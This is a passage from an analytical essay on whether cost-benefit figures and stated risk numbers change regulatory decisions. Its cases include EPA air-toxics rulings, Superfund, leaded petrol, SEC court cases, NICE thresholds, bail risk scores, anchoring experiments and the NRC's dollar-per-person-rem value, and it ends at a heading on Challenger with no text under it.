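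The EPA's decisions on toxic air pollutants provide better evidence about whether cost estimates affect decisions, because a court changed how the agency could use those estimates. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety" and did not allow it to consider costs, but the agency considered them anyway. Before 1987, its decisions implied that preventing a cancer was worth about $16 million. That year a court ruled that the EPA must first reduce the risk to an acceptable level and only then consider costs. In the decisions that followed, the implied value rose to $194 million.

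In 1984 and again in 1989, the EPA considered limiting radioactive emissions from plants that make elemental phosphorus. Its decisions illustrate the change. The table compares three of its options, using the agency's estimates.

| Option | Cancers prevented per year | Cost per year | Cost per cancer prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984, strictest limit | 0.041 | $3.45 million | $84 million | Rejected |
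| 1989, moderate limit | 0.048 | $2.4 million | $50 million | Adopted |
| 1989, going from the moderate to the strictest limit | 0.022 | $20 million | $909 million | Rejected |

At $16 million per cancer, the EPA would have rejected all three. The moderate limit lowered the most exposed person's cancer risk to 1 in 10,000. The regression suggests that after the ruling, the agency considered costs only when the risk was below roughly that level, which fits its refusal to set a stricter limit.

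This comes close to the counterfactual test. The EPA chose differently after a court barred it from using cost estimates in some of its decisions, so the estimates had probably influenced its earlier choices. Van Houtven and Cropper found no sign that the change had begun a few years before the ruling. The ruling may have made the EPA more cautious in other ways, but general caution would probably have reduced the weight it gave to costs even where the risk was already low, and that weight did not change.

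Before 1987, cost estimates made the EPA less protective. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much society should pay to prevent a case of cancer, which a regression cannot determine.

### Hazardous waste sites

The evidence from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, is less favourable. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) studied the EPA's decisions at 130 sites, including how much risk it aimed to leave after each cleanup. They found that political variables and biases in how people perceive risk largely explained the target risk levels. One bias resembled anchoring, in which the first number people see influences their later estimates. Regulators also did not distinguish risks to people living near a site from risks to people who might live there in the future.

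Political factors affected spending most at the least efficient cleanups. In a related study of 150 sites, *How costly is "clean"?*, Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) calculated that most cleanups would each prevent fewer than 0.1 cancers and cost more than $100 million per cancer prevented.

Other researchers found that costs did matter. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* reports that a study of 110 sites showed the EPA balanced benefits and costs as far as the law allowed. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper analysed over 100 sites and found that the agency preferred permanent solutions but disliked expensive ones. At larger sites, it seemed willing to pay up to $40 million more to incinerate contaminated soil than to contain it in place.

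These findings can be reconciled. An official who chooses the cheaper of two cleanup methods is responding to cost, even if both cost far more than the cleanup is worth. A regression can therefore find that costs predicted the choice of method at sites where a strict cost-benefit test would have rejected both.

### Evidence from many agencies

Researchers could study these decisions because the EPA had estimated the number of cancers for many of them. Officials often have much less information. Hahn and Tetlock cite a review of 74 economic analyses of environmental rules. Of these, 69 percent gave no quantitative information on net benefits (benefits minus costs), so officials could hardly have used net-benefit figures from them.

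Hahn and Tetlock found no evidence that economic analysis had had "a significant general impact" on regulation, only anecdotes in which it had made a difference. The main statistical test they describe is by Farrow, who examined 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991. Rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than adopted ones, but the difference should have been large if reviewers had used cost estimates to remove the worst rules. Final rules also did not cost less per life saved than proposed ones.

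Other figures support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The cost per life saved ranged from $100,000 for a rule on childproof lighters to more than $100 billion for one on solid waste. An agency trying to save as many lives as possible for the money would not produce such a range, although Congress required some of the expensive rules. Of 95 major rules issued between 1995 and 2005 with substantial costs and benefits estimated in dollars, 14 appeared to have costs greater than their benefits. The other 81 passed the cost-benefit test, either because agencies dropped bad rules or because they estimated benefits generously.

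Shapiro and Morrall (2012), in *The triumph of regulatory politics*, asked whether agencies that analyse a rule more thoroughly issue better rules. Both had worked in the White House office that reviews regulations, and they supported cost-benefit analysis. They compared 109 major rules issued between 2000 and 2009 and found little correlation between the amount of information in an analysis and the rule's net benefits.

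Political attention predicted net benefits better. Shapiro and Morrall counted a rule as controversial if it drew many public comments or came out in an administration's last six months. In *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), they report that 17 of 25 uncontroversial rules had above-median net benefits, while 30 of 44 controversial rules were below the median.

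Low net benefits may have caused the controversy rather than resulted from it, because a rule with high costs and modest benefits gives people more reason to object. The agencies also estimated the net benefits themselves. And if they analyse difficult rules more thoroughly, the analysis could improve those rules and still show no correlation with net benefits.

A more direct approach is to read what agencies say about their decisions. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, a study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, covers every economically significant rule that agencies proposed that year. About 20 percent of the rules contained some indication that the agency's regulatory analysis had influenced a significant decision, while more than 40 percent contained no evidence that the agency had used its analysis. Agencies that produced better analyses also appeared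 to use them more.

These percentages could be too high or too low, because agencies do not record every influence on a decision and may write an analysis to justify a choice they have already made. Agency economists told one interviewer that such justification is common.

White House review changes rules, but cost-benefit numbers may not be the reason. One study summarised in Ellig and Fike's *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016) found that reviewers changed more rules than they left alone, and that changes were more likely when interest groups had met the reviewers. Other studies summarised there found that the reviews had little systematic effect on how cost-effective the rules were.

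Hahn and Tetlock nevertheless supported doing more analysis, partly because it may deter agencies from proposing bad rules, an effect that most statistical studies would miss. They also cited 12 case studies of EPA rules. The economists involved all said that their analysis had improved the rule, reducing costs in all 12 cases and increasing benefits in five. Those economists were judging their own work, but the pattern is plausible. They said that analysis helped settle details such as how strict a rule should be, and seldom led anyone to rethink the problem.

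Cost-benefit analysis can be worth paying for even if its effect on decisions is small. Hahn and Tetlock estimated that analysing and reviewing a major rule cost about $720,000, or $72 million a year for 100 rules. If this increased the net benefits of just one of those rules by $100 million, it would pay for itself, but a regression across all 100 would probably not detect the effect.

### Leaded petrol

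The best example of such a rule is the American phase-down of leaded petrol. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 planning to eliminate the limits on lead it had inherited, but ended up making them much stricter.

According to Hahn and Tetlock, a first analysis found that the benefits of reducing lead exceeded the costs by so much that officials quickly organised a more detailed one. The second analysis found that going further than the EPA had proposed would bring net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion over four years.

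| Item | $ billion (1983 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Benefit: lower blood pressure in adults | more than 18 |
| Benefit: less vehicle maintenance | about 3 |
| Benefit: less medical treatment and remedial teaching for children | almost 2 |
| Benefit: less pollution from drivers putting leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded | about 0.6 |
| Cost to refiners | less than 2 |

Reduced blood pressure accounts for more than three quarters of the benefits. It is also the benefit a sceptic would attack first, because it depends on a chain of estimates linking petrol to blood lead, blood lead to blood pressure, and blood pressure to illness and death. The other benefits come to about $5.6 billion and still exceed the costs by almost $4 billion. An official could therefore reject the largest benefit entirely and still favour the stricter limit, whereas the result of the NRC's analysis of filtered vents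 reversed under different plausible assumptions.

Several things suggest that the analysis changed the decision. The administration had made its preference known beforehand, and the final rule went against it. The stricter limit also came after the detailed analysis. Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw the review of the rule at the White House budget office, later said that the analysis had "persuaded everyone" that leaded petrol did far more harm than they had thought, and as an official in a deregulating administration he had no obvious reason to want a stricter rule.

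However, DeMuth was speaking years later and had an interest in showing that his office's reviews were useful. Anne Burford, whom many people regarded as unsympathetic to environmentalists, resigned as head of the EPA in 1983. Her departure could explain why the agency became willing to regulate lead, but it does not easily explain why the budget office agreed.

Officials may not have needed the dollar figures, since doctors might have persuaded them with the evidence on blood lead alone. But the figures let analysts show that drivers' savings on maintenance would cover the cost to refiners, even without putting a value on health. The model of refineries also improved the design of the rule by showing that refiners could save another $200 million if those that cut lead early could bank credits for later use.

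### What the courts changed

The people who read the lead analysis were willing to change their minds. When an agency is unwilling, courts can put pressure on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, is a useful case because judges rejected several of its rules over their economic analysis. *Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable* (Ellig 2016) treats these rulings as a natural experiment.

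In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington sent back an SEC rule that required most mutual funds to have an independent chair, partly because the SEC had not considered what the funds would have to spend to comply. The SEC adopted the rule again a week later, and the court then struck it down. In 2009 the court faulted a rule on annuities because the SEC had claimed it would increase competition without finding out how much competition already existed. The most important ruling came in 2011, in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, on a rule that helped shareholders nominate company directors. The court found, among other faults, that the SEC had calculated the benefits and the costs using different assumptions about how often shareholders would use the rule.

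In 2012 the SEC's staff issued guidance that brought economists into rulemaking from the start. The agency also more than doubled its number of financial economists with doctorates. Ellig used the Mercatus Center's method to score the SEC's economic analyses from before and after the guidance. They improved substantially and caught up with executive agencies' analyses of their own financial rules.

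There is much less evidence that the SEC's decisions improved. The SEC explained more clearly how analysis had helped it find workable solutions and discard poor ones. But it became no better at explaining how net benefits had affected its choices, mainly because it still did not quantify benefits well enough to calculate net benefits. Ellig compared the analyses and what the SEC said about using them, not the rules themselves, so an agency that wants to avoid losing in court could raise its score by writing a better defence of the same rule.

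The courts changed some outcomes directly, because the rules they struck down did not take effect. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA had to consider costs when deciding whether to regulate toxic emissions from power stations, but it did not say how much weight the agency should give them. The EPA had estimated that its rule would cost $9.6 billion a year but said that this estimate had played no part in its decision to regulate.

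The 1987 ruling on air pollutants had a larger measured effect on an agency's own choices than the SEC cases did. It told the EPA when it could consider costs, while the rulings in the SEC cases demanded better reasons, which an agency can supply without changing its decision.

### A published price for health

None of these American agencies had to say in advance what cost per life it would accept. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) comes close to doing so by publishing the range of cost-effectiveness it normally applies when it advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in poorer health.

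Suppose NICE will normally accept up to £30,000 per QALY. A new drug costs £24,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and provides an extra 0.6 QALYs, which is £40,000 per QALY, so the manufacturer can expect a refusal. If it cuts the price by £6,000 per patient, the drug meets the limit of £30,000 per QALY.

NICE's records would then show an approval at an acceptable price. A researcher who compared approvals with costs per QALY would find that the drug fitted the pattern, but might not see that the limit had saved £6,000 per patient. A published limit can lead a company to change its offer before any committee meets. The EPA's implied $49 million for asbestos could not have had this effect, because nobody knew the figure until researchers calculated it afterwards.

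A published range also makes exceptions easier to identify. If NICE recommends a treatment that costs more per QALY than the range allows, anyone can see that another consideration outweighed cost-effectiveness and ask what it was. But NICE's committees still have to judge which estimate of the cost per QALY to believe. When trials are short, that estimate can depend heavily on how long analysts assume the benefit will last. If the drug in the example provided 0.8 extra QALYs instead of 0.6, it would meet the limit at its original price. A committee that wanted to approve it could therefore stay within the published range by accepting the assumption of a longer benefit.

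## How people respond to a stated number: trials and anchoring

NICE's committees all know the published range, so nobody can observe what they would have decided without it. Researchers can measure how a number affects decisions by running a randomised trial in which some people are given the number and others are not. They have done this with doctors, military officers and judges, but much less often with the engineers who write safety cases.

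### Heart-risk scores

A doctor can calculate a patient's probability of a heart attack or stroke, usually over ten years, from age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits. A doctor who skips the calculation still has the same facts. Trials of these risk scores therefore come close to the stricter form of the counterfactual test, which compares a number with the same information left unquantified.

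Karmali, Persell and colleagues (2017) pooled 41 such trials, with about 194,000 participants, in the Cochrane review *Risk scoring for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*.

| Outcome | With a risk score | Usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started or increased a cholesterol drug | 15.7% | 10.7% | 11 |
| Started or increased a blood pressure drug | 17.2% | 11.4% | 8 |
| Had a heart attack, stroke or similar event | 5.4% | 5.3% | 3 |

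Doctors prescribed more when they had the score. About one extra patient in 20 started or increased a cholesterol drug, and systolic blood pressure was nearly 3 mmHg lower on average. But just as many patients had heart attacks and strokes.

These results are compatible because the expected benefit would have been too small to detect. Suppose the extra 5 patients in every 100 each had a 10 percent risk and the drug prevented a quarter of events. That would prevent about 0.1 events per 100 patients, lowering the rate from 5.3 to 5.2 percent. The pooled trials could not rule out any rate between about 5.0 and 5.7 percent. Also, most of the trials that counted heart attacks did not count prescriptions.

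In some trials, doctors received reminders or counselling material along with the score, which may account for part of the increase in prescribing. The number of prescriptions also doesn't show whether the right people got them. If a doctor uses the scores to take one low-risk patient off a drug and put a high-risk patient on it, the total stays the same.

A later British trial tested whether a risk estimate adds anything to the advice that usually comes with it. Silarova, Sharp and colleagues (2019) divided 956 blood donors into four groups. One group received nothing, another received lifestyle advice online, and the other two received the same advice with an estimate of their heart risk, which for one group included genetic risk. After twelve weeks, activity monitors showed no difference in how much the groups exercised. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding, because patients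 may find it harder to change a habit than doctors find it to write a prescription.

### Percentages or words for a risky mission

Intelligence agencies have long preferred words such as "likely" to percentages, partly because they fear that a number would look more rigorous than it is and encourage leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel, and on people recruited online.

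Participants read about proposed operations and rated their support on a seven-point scale. In one scenario, American special forces would try to rescue three hostages in Syria. Half the participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that, if they were there, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. The other half read "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead. Other scenarios covered a drone strike and aid to local forces, each in optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions.

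| Participants | Scenario | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 208 officials | Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.92 |
| 199 officials on another course | Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All | −0.45 |
| 1,458 people online | Hostage rescue, neutral version | −0.98 |

If anything, numbers made readers more cautious rather than bolder. They also made the 199 officials on the second course more willing to wait for further information (4.1 on the scale, against 3.1 with words). But the evidence for officials is limited to one scenario, the hostage rescue. Among the first 208 officials, only one of the nine versions gave a significant result, and nine comparisons have more than a one in three chance of producing at least one by luck. The second group's results make luck an unlikely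 explanation for the hostage rescue finding, but that group did not see the other operations.

The numerical version may also have described a worse mission than the verbal one. Friedman and colleagues turned "unlikely" into 35 percent for the chance of harming civilians, but in a survey they use elsewhere in the same article, people read "unlikely" as 16 percent. By that survey's figures, the verbal version also implied a 59 percent chance of finding and freeing the hostages, compared with 52 percent in the numerical version. Readers saw a scale that showed where each word belonged, which may have narrowed the gap. Still, some officials who saw numbers may have been less keen on the mission simply because the odds looked worse.

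Both versions included a warning that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment therefore shows how people treat a number with a caveat attached, whereas many risk assessments put the caveat in an appendix or omit it.

In another experiment, the first group of officials and a separate online sample estimated probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, either in percentages or by choosing one of seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues scored the answers by squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for a 90 percent estimate is 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

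Officials who used percentages did 14 percent worse on this measure, entirely because they chose more extreme values. The gap was concentrated among the weakest estimators, and officials who scored better than the median did about equally well with either format. The gap also shrank to 6 or 8 percent when the researchers interpreted the phrases differently. To compare the formats fairly, the researchers had rounded every percentage to the average for its phrase, so distinguishing 65 percent from 70 could not improve an official's score.

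The second experiment is more worrying for a risk assessor. Readers seem to handle a stated probability reasonably well, but an untrained person asked to supply one may express too much certainty. Training appears to help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a follow-up with 1,894 officials in which two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

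### Risk scores in bail hearings

Judges who set bail, unlike officials answering a survey about hostages, make decisions with real consequences, since a defendant they release may commit another crime. Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether the defendant will be rearrested or fail to return for trial.

Kentucky has used some form of risk score for defendants since the 1970s, and a 2011 law required judges to consider it. The law also made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases from the state in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Judges sharply changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Even that small increase disappeared within a few years as judges returned to their old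 habits. While the increase lasted, more defendants missed court dates or were arrested again.

The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* compares Kentucky with Virginia, which adopted risk scores statewide in 2002. Both states wanted to reduce their jail and prison populations, and many judges in both states ignored the recommendations that came with the scores.

Stevenson's before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the new default. The economist Alex Albright could separate them because the recommendations Kentucky's system gave judges changed between 2011 and 2013, while the predictions stayed the same. The recommendations affected bail decisions independently of the predictions, plausibly because a judge who follows an official recommendation is less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffends. Some of the apparent effect of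 a risk score therefore comes from the rule about what to do at a given score.

In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Imai, Greiner and colleagues (2023) report a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the risk scores and a recommendation based on them in some cases but not in others. They found little overall effect on decisions. Because the judge always received the two together, the trial cannot show the effect of the scores alone.

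Because the effect in Kentucky faded, the other trials may overstate the lasting effect of stating a number. If Stevenson had stopped after six months, she would have reported a larger effect than the one that lasted. Most trials of stated numbers are shorter than six months, and in the security experiment people saw each number once.

### Anchoring

A number seen first can anchor later estimates even when it carries no information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) demonstrated this in *Judgment under Uncertainty* with a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They spun it in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and what the percentage was. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65.

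One explanation is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a sensible answer and stop as soon as they reach a plausible one. Tversky and Kahneman supported this with an arithmetic problem that students had five seconds to answer. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but far too little, since the correct answer is 40,320.

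The other explanation is selective recall. When people consider whether the anchor might be right, they recall facts that support it, and those facts are then the easiest to remember when they make their own estimate. An engineer asked whether a valve fails more or less often than once in 100,000 demands may think first of the years in which it worked perfectly, but may think of the time it stuck if the stated figure is once in 100.

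The explanations imply different remedies. If people stop adjusting too early, paying them for accuracy or telling them to try harder should help. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2005) found that this helps when people think of the starting point themselves, but not when someone else supplies it. An earlier risk study or a legal limit comes from someone else, so selective recall probably explains anchoring in risk assessment better than early stopping does.

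Anchoring also affects professionals. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, asked American federal magistrate judges to set damages for a serious injury. Some of them first had to rule on a plainly hopeless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the legal minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, and the others $1,249,000. The threshold had no bearing on the injury, but mentioning it lowered the average award by 29 percent.

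In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a 3 and 7.8 months after a 9. Studies like this are small, but anchoring is one of the more dependable effects in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated several anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found large effects.

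Few experiments have tested people who assess industrial risk. A small experiment by Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook (2005) is among the closest. They asked people to estimate how long a software project would take, and participants who had read a manager's uninformed guess of 20 months gave much longer estimates than those who had read a guess of two months. A programmer eventually finds out how long the project took, but an analyst who estimates that a reactor will have an accident once in 100,000 years never gets a useful correction from experience. This lack of feedback ought to make anchoring worse, although nobody appears to have shown this with a realistic safety case. However, analysts build a total from many separate inputs and would have to anchor on those too, which gives them a protection that the participants lacked.

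### The one-in-a-million cancer risk

If regulators anchor on stated numbers, they should keep using some of them after the original reasons no longer apply. The best-known possible example is the practice of treating a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million as negligible.

Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traces the 10⁻⁶ figure to Thanksgiving 1959, when residues of a weedkiller that could cause cancer turned up in cranberries. The US health department asked the National Cancer Institute what doses of such chemicals were safe. In response, the statisticians Mantel and Bryan (1961) worked out how to extrapolate from animal experiments to very low doses. Their method required a target risk, and they defined "virtual safety" as one in 100 million without deriving that number from anything.

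The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed such a target for livestock drugs. Farmers could use a cancer-causing drug only if it left no residue in the meat, but chemists kept finding smaller traces, so a drug could become illegal just because laboratories had improved. The FDA decided that a test only had to detect the dose that carried a very small risk. In its final rule of 1977, reproduced in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, it set that risk at one in a million. It called this risk "of insignificant public health concern" and noted that a person's chance of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 a year.

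The change was less drastic than it looks. Mantel and Bryan assumed that risk falls slowly as the dose falls, and on their curve a hundredfold higher risk corresponds to a dose only about seven times higher. If risk were proportional to dose, the permitted dose would have risen a hundredfold.

Other regulators then used one in a million for different purposes, including the cleanup of hazardous waste. Kelly asked agencies where the figure came from, and none could document its origin. An official at one federal agency replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions". The figure is still in use. For example, *Plastic Additives in Single-Use and Reusable Menstrual Products* classifies a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million as negligible.

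Kelly concludes that the level is arbitrary, which fairly describes its origin. But any line between small and negligible risks must be partly a matter of choice, and the FDA gave a reason for its choice. Applying the figure to waste sites was less justified, because a stricter limit there can cost tens of millions of dollars and may protect only a few people.

Regulators have also accepted lifetime risks above one in a million. *Occurrence of Phthalate Esters in Coffee and Risk Assessment* reports that the EPA accepts lifetime risks of up to one in 10,000 and that Health Canada uses one in 100,000. The British "broadly acceptable" level is one in a million per year, which over a 70-year life is 70 times a lifetime risk of one in a million.

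### The price of a radiation dose

Two editions of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, from 1995 and 2022, describe the origin of the dollar value in the agency's backfit formula. In 1975 the commissioners wanted to compare the cost of filtering a reactor's routine emissions with the radiation dose avoided. Published studies valued a person-rem at $10 to $980. The commissioners said they had no adequate basis for choosing a figure, and adopted $1,000 as an "interim measure".

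The table adjusts the later history for US consumer prices.

| Year | Value per person-rem | What it covered | Equivalent in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | Health | $4,400 |
| 1985 | $1,000 | Health and property outside the plant | $2,200 |
| 1995 | $2,000 | Health | $3,100 |
| 2022 | $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) | Health | $5,200 |

In 1985, NRC staff kept the figure at $1,000 but decided that it would now cover property damage as well as health. The part left for health must therefore have shrunk, and inflation had already halved the value of the total. In 1983, the commissioners had proposed raising the figure with inflation and invited comments. Commenters who thought it too low named no alternative. The commissioners dropped the figure from their final policy statement in 1986, but staff continued to use it.

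In 1995 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finally derived a value for averting one person-rem of radiation exposure. They multiplied $3 million for a statistical life by a risk of 7 in 10,000 per person-rem, which gives $2,100, and rounded it to $2,000. They also began to discount future health benefits at 7 percent a year, so the value of averting one person-rem a year for 20 years rose only from $20,000 to $21,200. The commission called the net effect "a wash" for most purposes. For severe accidents, the benefits could rise considerably because analysts now counted property damage separately.

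The 1995 policy also made the new value hard to change. Staff would revise it only if new inputs altered the figure after rounding to the nearest thousand dollars, so the calculated value would have to pass $2,500. Inflation alone would have raised it that far by about 2003. Staff started their review in 2009, the commissioners approved an update in 2013, and the final version came out in 2022. It multiplies $9 million by 5.8 in 10,000 to give $5,200. In real terms, the result is only 18 percent above the interim guess of 1975, after four decades of work on the value of life and the effects of radiation.

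The original $1,000 also remained in use. According to the 2022 edition, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never updated its 1975 rule on routine emissions, the only place where its regulations state the figure. Designers of waste treatment systems still had to use $1,000, unadjusted for inflation, while analysts assessing accidents used $5,200.

Freezing the dose value may have changed few decisions. In 1995 staff judged that the value would have to rise at least tenfold before it was worth reopening any past decision on waste systems. For other decisions, the value would have mattered most when a measure was close to breaking even, but staff said that people relied mainly on other considerations when a measure came within a factor of five of that point. In the filtered vent analysis, doubling the dose value barely affected the result because health was a small part of the benefit.

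### Anchoring or precedent

Neither history proves that regulators were anchored, because precedent would produce the same pattern. A regulator may keep a figure it no longer believes because companies have designed plants around it, because two applicants ought to face the same test, or because changing a regulation takes years and may end in court. Some of these are good reasons, whereas an anchored person stays near the figure without a reason and thinks the estimate is their own.

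To tell anchoring from following precedent, a researcher could ask officials for their own best estimate. Officials who follow precedent should be able to say that $1,000 is out of date and name a quite different figure, while anchored officials would sincerely estimate something close to $1,000. A researcher could also ask newcomers who have never seen the official figure. Their estimates should differ from those of experienced staff only if the staff are anchored.

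The evidence on the dose value points mostly to precedent. Staff openly described it as outdated, and many plant owners already used more than $2,000 per person-rem when deciding how far to protect their own workers, though labour costs explain part of that. The $1,000 figure lasted longest where it was written into a regulation, as one would expect from legal inertia. There are also hints of anchoring. In 1975 the commissioners chose a round number just above the top of the published range, and in 1983 critics objected to the figure without proposing another. But a round number is also convenient, and the critics may have thought it was the NRC's job to find a better one.

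The cancer figure is harder to explain by anchoring, since the FDA moved a hundredfold away from the number it started with. The figure's later spread looks more like copying. An official who adopts another agency's figure doesn't have to defend a new one, and once enough agencies have done so, anyone who chooses a different figure has to explain why.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Collecting independent estimates before discussion has the most support. In the Delphi method, experts write down their estimates privately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about as accurate in two. Delphi groups were also usually more accurate than a simple average of first estimates, so discussion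 or feedback helps as long as it comes after the private estimates. When participants in a study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) saw one another's answers too soon, their estimates converged and they grew more confident without becoming more accurate as a group.

This protects a panel from anchoring on its most senior member's first estimate. It does not help when everyone already knows the number, as reactor analysts know the limit of 10⁻⁵ on added risk. For that case, more direct evidence supports considering the opposite, which means listing reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to German mechanics and dealers and mentioned that a friend thought it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts who heard the higher figure valued the car about 1,000 marks higher than those who heard the lower one. When the researcher also asked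 them for arguments against the friend's figure, the difference fell to about 350 marks.

That is a reduction of two thirds among people judging a real machine in their own trade. But it comes from one modest experiment in which the experts answered within minutes. A safety team that had to list objections to every input might soon do it by rote. The technique also works only if someone notices which number is the anchor.

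Of the proposed remedies for anchoring, showing a range has the least evidence. A range helps decision-makers see how uncertain an estimate is, but they can still anchor on either end or on the middle. Estimators also tend to make their ranges too narrow. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that this improves when people think about the lower and upper limits separately, presumably because they recall different evidence for each. That finding concerns the estimator's overconfidence and does not show that the reader avoids anchoring.

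None of these techniques would have updated the $1,000 in the NRC's regulation, because the people applying it could not choose another figure. When a number is kept by precedent, someone needs to be required to recalculate it on a set date. The 2022 edition includes a method for keeping the general dose value current, but that method does not apply to the 1975 rule.

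## Numbers made to fit a choice, and numbers set aside

In post-hoc rationalisation, people first make a choice for reasons other than the numbers, and analysts then produce figures that support it. This differs from regulators keeping an outdated figure by precedent, because that figure existed before the decision. Decision-makers can also receive an honest estimate and disregard it.

### How an analysis comes to follow a decision

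An analysis can end up supporting a decision without anyone setting out to falsify it, often because it arrives too late to change the decision. *Reforming Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Harrington, Heinzerling and Morgenstern, 2009) describes this happening at the EPA. Staff settle the main features of a rule early, sometimes at a middle level of the agency, and then start work on monitoring, data collection and enforcement. Top officials are supposed to receive the draft cost-benefit analysis three weeks before the final internal review, but reportedly often get it later. If the analysis favours a different rule, there is strong internal pressure not to change course.

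Analysts may also examine too few alternatives. In 2003 EPA staff were working on a rule that would have cut mercury emissions from power stations by nearly 90 percent by 2007. Top managers told them to stop and instead draft a trading scheme that would cut emissions by 70 percent, but not until nearly 2030. The stricter rule would have cost much more, and Harrington and colleagues take no position on which was better. But they think the EPA should perhaps have included the abandoned rule in its published analysis, so that readers could see the range of options.

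Revising assumptions in only one direction can have a similar effect. Suppose the limit for a plant is 10 accidents per million years, and analysts first estimate 14. They look for assumptions that were too pessimistic and find three. Correcting each one lowers the estimate by 15 percent, to 11.9, then 10.1, then 8.6, and they stop because the plant now passes. Each revision may be reasonable, but the analysts didn't look for assumptions that were too optimistic, and they wouldn't have looked for errors at all if the first estimate had been 8.6.

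This process tends to produce results just inside the limit. Rae and colleagues therefore recommend questioning any estimate that comes close to its target. They quote the Lewis committee, which reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, on "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters".

### What agency economists reported

The most direct evidence comes from people who write economic analyses for regulators. Williams (2008), in *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies*, interviewed senior economists from seven US departments and agencies. Twelve of them rated the influence of economic analysis on their agency's rules on a scale from 1 (almost none) to 10 (large and regular). Their ratings ranged from 2 to 10 and averaged 5.5, but they thought the score should be about 8.

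Most of the economists acknowledged pressure to make an analysis agree with a decision already made, though all of them called it subtle. One had never seen anyone rewarded for an analysis that suggested less regulation. Another said the purpose of the analysis was to put "a nice neat packaging" on the decision.

Williams, a regulatory economist for more than 25 years, describes much cruder pressure at the FDA. The official drafting the agency's rule on seafood safety told him that its main aim was to stop Congress from moving the seafood programme to another department. When the costs turned out to be about ten times the benefits, managers told Williams not to come back to work unless he agreed to change the numbers. He gave in, and the office responsible for the rule dictated lower costs, although he kept his own estimate in the document as an upper bound. For the benefits, managers relied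 on two scientists, one about to retire and the other unfamiliar with the rule, who estimated that it would prevent half of all illnesses from seafood.

In this case the number was shaped to fit the choice, but the evidence is Williams's own account of a dispute he lost. His interviews also used a small, non-random sample, and economists have an interest in saying that agencies should listen to them more.

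Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions from the published documents. In *The Clean Air Interstate Rule's Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Wagner (2009) called the EPA's analysis of a rule on power station pollution that drifts across state lines "advocacy dressed up as policy analysis". According to Harrington and colleagues, Wagner suggests that agencies write such analyses mainly to defend their rules in court. The EPA compared its proposal only with existing regulation. It described children's asthma symptoms in great detail but did not analyse deaths from ozone or damage to ecosystems.

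Those omissions made the rule's benefits look smaller, so the EPA was not simply inflating its case. It more likely left benefits out because those it had counted were already enough to defend the rule. An official deciding how strict to make the rule would also have needed to know the missing benefits, because they might have justified a stricter one.

### The space shuttle before Challenger

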